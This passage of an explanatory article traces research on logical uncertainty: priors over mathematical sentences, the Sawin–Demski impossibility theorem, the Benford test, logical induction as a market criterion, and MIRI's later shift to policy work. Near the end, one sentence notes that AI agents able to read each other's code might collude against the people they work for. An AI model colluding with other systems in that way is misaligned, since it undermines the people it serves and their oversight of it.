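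For that reason, Hutter and colleagues also adopted a principle they trace to Antoine Augustin Cournot, that zero probability means impossibility. Its strong form requires a positive probability for every sentence that holds in some model, which conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For example, the sentence "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA" holds in some models of PA that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the Gaifman condition forces its probability to 0. Hutter and colleagues proved that a prior can meet both the Gaifman condition and a weaker form of Cournot's principle. They put the probability on models in which, roughly, every false "for every" claim has a counterexample that the language can name.

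Their prior has most of the properties one could want, but no program can approximate it. This follows from a theorem that Will Sawin and Demski proved in July 2013 and MIRI released in December 2014. The theorem concerns two kinds of sentence. A Π₁ sentence has the form "for every x, …", where a finite computation can check each case. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a finite computation can check each choice of x and y. One example is the twin prime conjecture, which is equivalent to the claim that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. Sawin and Demski showed that if a computable method converges to probability 1 on every true Π₁ sentence and meets some mild coherence conditions, it will converge to arbitrarily low probabilities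 for some short, true Π₂ sentences.

A sentence about its own probability shows how this can happen. Suppose a program revises its probabilities in stages, and that they converge to a coherent distribution that gives every true Π₁ sentence probability 1. With the coding that Gödel used, one can write a Π₂ sentence G that amounts to this:

> For every k above 0, there is a stage later than k at which the program gives G a probability below 1/k.

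1. Suppose G is false. Then there is some k for which the program gives G at least 1/k at every stage later than k.
2. The claim that it does so is a true Π₁ sentence, so its probability converges to 1.
3. That claim contradicts G, so the probability of G converges to 0.
4. But a probability that stays at or above 1/k can't converge to 0. So G is true.
5. Since G is true, its probability drops below every 1/k at some later stage. It converges, so it converges to 0.

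The program ends up assigning probability zero to a true sentence. The prior of Hutter and colleagues gives positive probability to every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers, so no program can converge to it.

A commenter on *Sphere packing and logical uncertainty* found the theorem unsurprising because the full theory of the natural numbers is not computable. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* defends priors like Hutter's by arguing that some desirable properties require uncomputability, which is a fair reason to study them. But for a reasoner that somebody has to build, Gaifman inductivity looks like the easier property to give up. Demski's prior can still assign a general law a higher probability as more of its instances are confirmed, even if that probability must stop short of certainty.

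### Ninety per cent of a list

Paul Christiano was the first to notice a different failing of Demski's prior, and participants at the 2013 workshop spent much of their time on it. If a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of a long list of sentences are true, and knows nothing else that bears on any of them, it should give each one a probability of about 0.9. Hahn shows that Demski's prior does not assign these probabilities.

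If exactly nine of ten sentences are true and the process reaches them in order, it is as likely to draw the first sentence as its negation, so the first gets probability 1/2. If the first turns out true, the second also has a 1/2 chance of being true, and so on until one sentence comes out false, after which all the rest must be true. The overall probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, up to about 0.998 for the last two sentences. They average 0.9, as they must, but those for the early sentences are far too low.

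Hahn's own list has 10^100 sentences. The process tosses fair coins for about the first 2 × 10^99 it reaches. Half of those, a tenth of the whole list, come out false, so it must make the remaining 8 × 10^99 true. If it reached the sentences in a uniformly random order, each would get a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But it favours short sentences, so those with short descriptions come early and get about 0.5. This applies even to a sentence deep in the list if its position has a short formula. In Hahn's example, the position is found by multiplying a tower of sevens by π, rounding down and keeping the last hundred digits. Demski's prior gives that sentence an even chance of being false only because its number is easy to write.

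The participants had ideas for a repair but no finished proposal. Hahn thought the most promising was to restate the evidence as "a sentence drawn from the list, with short ones favoured, is true with probability 90%". But the language of the sentences cannot refer to the weights that favour short ones, so this would require new symbols and new rules of coherence. MIRI's researchers later turned the underlying requirement into a more precise criterion, the Benford test.

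### From ideal priors to limited reasoners

One reader on LessWrong doubted that the paper's list of properties should be applied to an ideal prior. An agent uses only a computable approximation, which may lack a property that the ideal prior has, and the agent changes its probabilities as it deduces more. The reader therefore argued for testing the limit of the whole algorithm, including its deductions. The author who replied agreed about the algorithm, but saw the properties as a "litmus test" for whether an idea was worth pursuing, and expected researchers to develop the prior and its approximation together.

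The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Because of the Sawin–Demski theorem, researchers know not to look for a computable method with a certain combination of properties, and Hahn's test exposed a defect in a prior that programs can approximate. However, neither result covers how a method behaves before it reaches the limit, and one of Open Philanthropy's advisers later objected to this gap.

Christiano started from the limited reasoner. At the 2013 workshop he proposed choosing, among the coherent assignments of probabilities to a finite set of sentences, the one that maximises a quantity resembling entropy, a measure of how uncommitted a distribution is. Coherence on a finite set is a finite list of linear equations, and computers can maximise entropy efficiently under such constraints. Two sentences must get equal probabilities only if the reasoner can prove them equivalent using sentences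 in the set, so it may doubt anything whose proof requires sentences outside the set.

In his 2014 report, Christiano developed a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. According to the abstract MIRI published, the main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences. Christiano also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, so observations can count for or against a theory. Soares and Fallenstein judged neither his prior nor Demski's fully satisfactory, and said it was not yet clear which properties a logical prior should or could have.

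Even a satisfactory prior would cover only sentences of logic, which Soares and Fallenstein regarded as only a starting point. Someone with the box and its blueprint may also have seen similar machines jam, or may trust an engineer who says that the ball usually goes left. Assigning a probability to every sentence of arithmetic does not by itself determine how much weight to give such evidence.

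## How far did the work of 2015 and 2016 answer the paper's questions?

By September 2016 MIRI's researchers had a computable method with most of the properties that people had wanted from a logical prior. The method came from a change of goal in forum posts that Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI and the University of California, Los Angeles, began writing in August 2015. He looked for a program whose probabilities are sensible while it is still running, rather than one ideal prior that programs could approximate.

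The difference can be shown with a spreadsheet that has a row for each sentence and a column for each day, where a program fills in one column of probabilities a day. Demski and others had studied where the probabilities in a single row end up. If PA settles the sentence, they converge to 0 or 1, however inaccurate the earlier entries were. Garrabrant took a long list of increasingly hard sentences and looked at one entry for each, from a day too early for the program to have found a proof. If a quarter of such sentences are true and nobody can quickly tell which, those entries should approach 0.25.

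### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) turned this aim into a test whose nth sentence is "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1". For n = 1, the number is 3³ = 27. For n = 2, it is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. For n = 3, it is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below, and probably nobody will ever learn its first digit.

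The numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3 are all powers of 3. The first digit of 3ᵏ is 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀(3) is below log₁₀(2). As k grows, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of powers of 3 that begin with 1 approaches log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. This is a case of Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many kinds of data. A program passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the nth sentence within a set time limit approaches log₁₀(2) as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues assumed without proof that the numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3 follow the law, but any sequence that follows it and grows fast enough would work.

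A programmer could pass the test by hard-coding the probability 0.301, so there is also a general version. A set of sentences is an irreducible pattern with probability p if a program can quickly recognise its members and the share of true sentences stays close to p in every subset that a quick program can pick out. After m examples, the share may differ from p by at most cK√(log log m)/√m, where K is the length of the program that picks the subset and c is a constant. Real coin tosses almost surely stay within such a bound. A program passes the general test if its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern.

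Their algorithm does this by looking for a good reference class:

1. It lists the short programs that accept the sentence. Each program defines a class to which the sentence belongs.
2. For each pair of these programs, X and Y, it looks at the earlier sentences that both accept and counts how many are true, using a proof search with a time limit.
3. It gives each candidate probability P a penalty for that pair. The penalty is large if X is a long program, or if the share of true sentences is too far from P for the number of examples.
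4. For each Y it keeps the X with the smallest penalty. It then returns the P whose largest remaining penalty is lowest.

Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern, and let Z be the program that recognises it. If P is close to p, Z can serve as X against every Y, and the penalty never exceeds a fixed constant. If P is wrong by a fixed amount, Z can serve as Y. The sentences that any short X shares with Z are true at a rate near p, so the penalty for the wrong P keeps growing with the number of examples. The algorithm therefore ends up near p.

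This is the kind of learning that Demski's prior lacks, as Hahn had shown with the 90% list. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make its probabilities obey the laws of probability in the limit.

### Two halves of the problem

MIRI's 2016 announcement, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, separates learning frequencies from respecting logical relations between sentences. As an example of the first, a reasoner should give about 10% probability to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7. As an example of the second, it should give "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before it can run the program.

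Garrabrant and colleagues proposed inductive coherence for the logical half. Its main condition concerns three lists of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time, meaning that the time to reach the nth entry grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If PA proves, for every n, that exactly one of the three nth entries is true, then the sum of their probabilities at stage n must approach 1. The other conditions are that the probability of a contradiction approaches 0, and that probabilities converge along any such list in which each sentence implies the next.

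If two of the three lists contain only contradictions, the third contains only theorems, and these conditions imply that the probability of its nth entry at stage n approaches 1, even if the proofs grow so fast that the program falls ever further behind in finding them. The version of Demski's prior that draws random programs can be adapted into an algorithm that meets all three conditions.

For the statistical half, Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor designed a forecaster that observes small computations and predicts large ones. The main difficulty is that answers may arrive after any length of delay. Suppose a thousand consecutive sentences all depend on one unknown digit of π. A forecaster should give each of them 50%, but one that happens to guess the digit will score better on all thousand. Their algorithm therefore evaluates forecasters on widely spaced predictions, so that one lucky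 guess counts only once. They could prove only very weak bounds on how long the algorithm takes to converge.

The two solutions were hard to combine because they work differently. One builds random theories and discards contradictions, which doesn't make its probabilities match observed frequencies. The other scores forecasts against results, but doesn't ensure that the probabilities of "odd" and "even" add up to 1. MIRI left open whether a single algorithm could do both.

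### Prices that no quick trader can exploit

Within months, Garrabrant and colleagues found a criterion, called logical induction, that treats probabilities as market prices. A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, and so on, where Pₙ(φ), the price of the sentence φ on day n, is a rational number from 0 to 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A deductive process publishes a growing finite set Dₙ of theorems. A trader is a program that writes a strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy sets how many shares of finitely many sentences to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. The trader's holdings have a plausible value under every assignment of truth values that makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values,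 taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no such trader exploits is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader's worst plausible position is a loss of $4.50 on day 9. On day 10 the trader holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. This market fails the criterion because the trader's gains grow without limit while its losses stay bounded.

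A trader can also profit without finding out which sentence is true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but settles neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and once the theorem appears, they are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment. If the market keeps offering these prices, a trader can exploit it, so the prices must come to reflect the logical relation between φ and ψ.

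The same pressure moves the market's prices toward the right frequencies. If the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents, and the digits are as unpredictable as they look, a trader who buys regularly makes an average of 5 cents a share. The trader can keep its possible loss small, however long the answers take, by holding at most one unsettled share at a time.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by simulating an ever larger pool of traders, giving each a budget, and merging them into one. On day n the algorithm searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment of truth values. Such prices always exist because the traders' strategies are continuous. Between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. The merged trader's total gains stay below $1, so no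 trader in the pool can exploit the market.

### What the criterion settles

The table compares the paper's two questions, and the main desired properties, with what logical induction achieves. "In the limit" describes the final price of a single sentence. "Asymptotically" describes the price on day n of the nth sentence in a list, as n grows, where a program can write out the list in polynomial time.

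| Question or property | What logical induction provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What is an impossible possibility? | An assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far, though a longer proof would rule it out | Defined |
| How likely should each one be? | No single prior, since many different markets meet the criterion | Replaced by a test |
| Coherence | Final prices form a coherent distribution, and earlier prices come to respect logical relations before proofs appear | Proved in the limit and asymptotically |
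| Positive probability for consistent sentences | A final price above 0 for every sentence the axioms do not refute | Proved only in the limit |
| Statistical patterns | Prices that approach the true frequency when no quick method predicts better | Proved asymptotically |
| Beliefs about its own beliefs | Accurate prices for claims about its own current prices | Proved asymptotically |
| Near-certainty about true general laws | Incompatible with the other properties, by the Sawin–Demski theorem | Impossible |
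| Running time | A computable algorithm, but a hopelessly slow one | Not achieved |
| Logical counterfactuals | No account of what follows from a false supposition | Not solved |

The limit on general laws matters little to a reasoner that only needs to predict particular runs of a program. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this for all inputs at once. The price of "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" will approach $1 by day n, long before anyone can run the program on that input, but the price of the general law will stay below $1 forever.

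The results on self-knowledge hold even for paradoxical sentences. One example is "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents". Traders buy if they expect the price to be below 80 cents and sell if they expect it to be above. The price on day n approaches 80 cents so closely that no quick trader can tell which side it will fall on.

A logical inductor's price for a sentence also approaches its current expectation of that sentence's later price. Its prices come to reflect some trust in its own axioms as well. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n increases. This is real progress on the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to judging a successor, but it doesn't provide a guarantee about any particular successor.

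The guarantees barely constrain the price of a single sentence on a given day. One could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, because one bad day cannot give a trader unlimited profits. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every margin ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Then one could test any sentence by searching for a proof while also checking whether its price ever violates one of these bounds. A theorem has a proof, and any other sentence has a final price below 1, so it must violate the bound for some ε. One of the searches would always succeed, giving a general method for telling theorems from non-theorems, and no such method exists. Both limits matter to the person with the blueprint, who has only one box and must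 answer before the ball drops.

Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) introduced the criterion on a mathematics blog, where the philosopher David Corfield raised a different complaint, that a logical inductor cannot concentrate on a question somebody wants answered. He thought that mathematicians' reasons for believing a particular conjecture, such as its analogy with a known result, were among the most interesting parts of the subject. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that a logical inductor will learn any analogy that a quick program can write out as two lists of sentences whose matching entries are usually true or false together. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies fit that description.

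Counterfactuals remain the largest gap for Soares and Fallenstein's purpose. Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. When the price of ψ is zero, they set this probability to 1 for every φ. An agent that is certain it will defect would therefore accept every claim about what happens if it cooperates. If the price of cooperating is above zero, the agent has an ordinary conditional probability, which can still mislead it, as in the cosmic-ray example. According to LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, part of the trouble is that people can easily imagine a coin landing the other way but find it hard to imagine a world with different mathematical facts.

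### Estimators and later work

One reader in the 2015 LessWrong discussion had proposed a different approach based on NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find. Whether a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols is such a problem, since a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. The reader wanted to use the best possible efficient program for estimating the chance that the answer is yes, and to apply it to both φ and "not φ". The probability of φ would then be the first estimate divided by the sum of the two. If the estimates were 6% for φ and 2% for "not φ", φ would get a probability of 0.06/0.08, or 75%.

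The reader conceded that this stays within one fixed set of axioms, but thought it might still help a parent system to predict its successor. If the successor divides its strategies into many groups and searches each group, the parent could estimate the outcome without repeating every search. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory of this kind in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). They call an estimator optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably smaller average squared error on problems drawn from a given distribution. This standard applies to typical problems of a given size, whereas logical induction concerns what happens as a market runs forever.

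Later researchers worked on some of the gaps. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent keeps testing simple strategies that come with predicted rewards, and follows those whose predictions hold up. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for estimators that can assess a program without a full proof. Such an estimator might first treat two conditions in the program as unrelated and multiply their probabilities, then revise the result when someone supplies an argument that they are linked. This is closer to what the person with the blueprint needs, because it concerns one program and the arguments available now.

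Logical induction is still used as a theoretical tool. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the field's problems, applies it to agents that can read each other's code. An agent called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that its opponent will cooperate, but it learns nothing from an unfinished search. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the opponent cooperating and adjust it as proofs come in. Agents that can read each other's code might also collude against the people they work for, and there has been very little research on how to design them. Researchers are also still studying the limits of such methods. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), for example, concerns what computable inductive logics cannot do.

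MIRI now does much less of this research. By the end of 2020, its leaders had lost hope in a technical programme begun in 2017, and they eventually turned to policy and public communication. According to a copy of MIRI's research page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, the institute is focused on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through talks with policymakers. MIRI's recent updates include a memo on China's willingness to take part in global AI governance, revised in October 2026, and a channel for AI news and analysis. A former employee says that MIRI never stopped doing technical alignment research, but that it is now a much smaller part of the institute's work.

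No other organisation has clearly taken its place either. In a comment on MIRI's June newsletter (2024), someone involved in the field wrote that agent foundations, the research area that includes logical uncertainty, still had no new institutional home. A network that applied for funding for several former MIRI researchers had received only small amounts, and most people still seemed likely to seek funding on their own.
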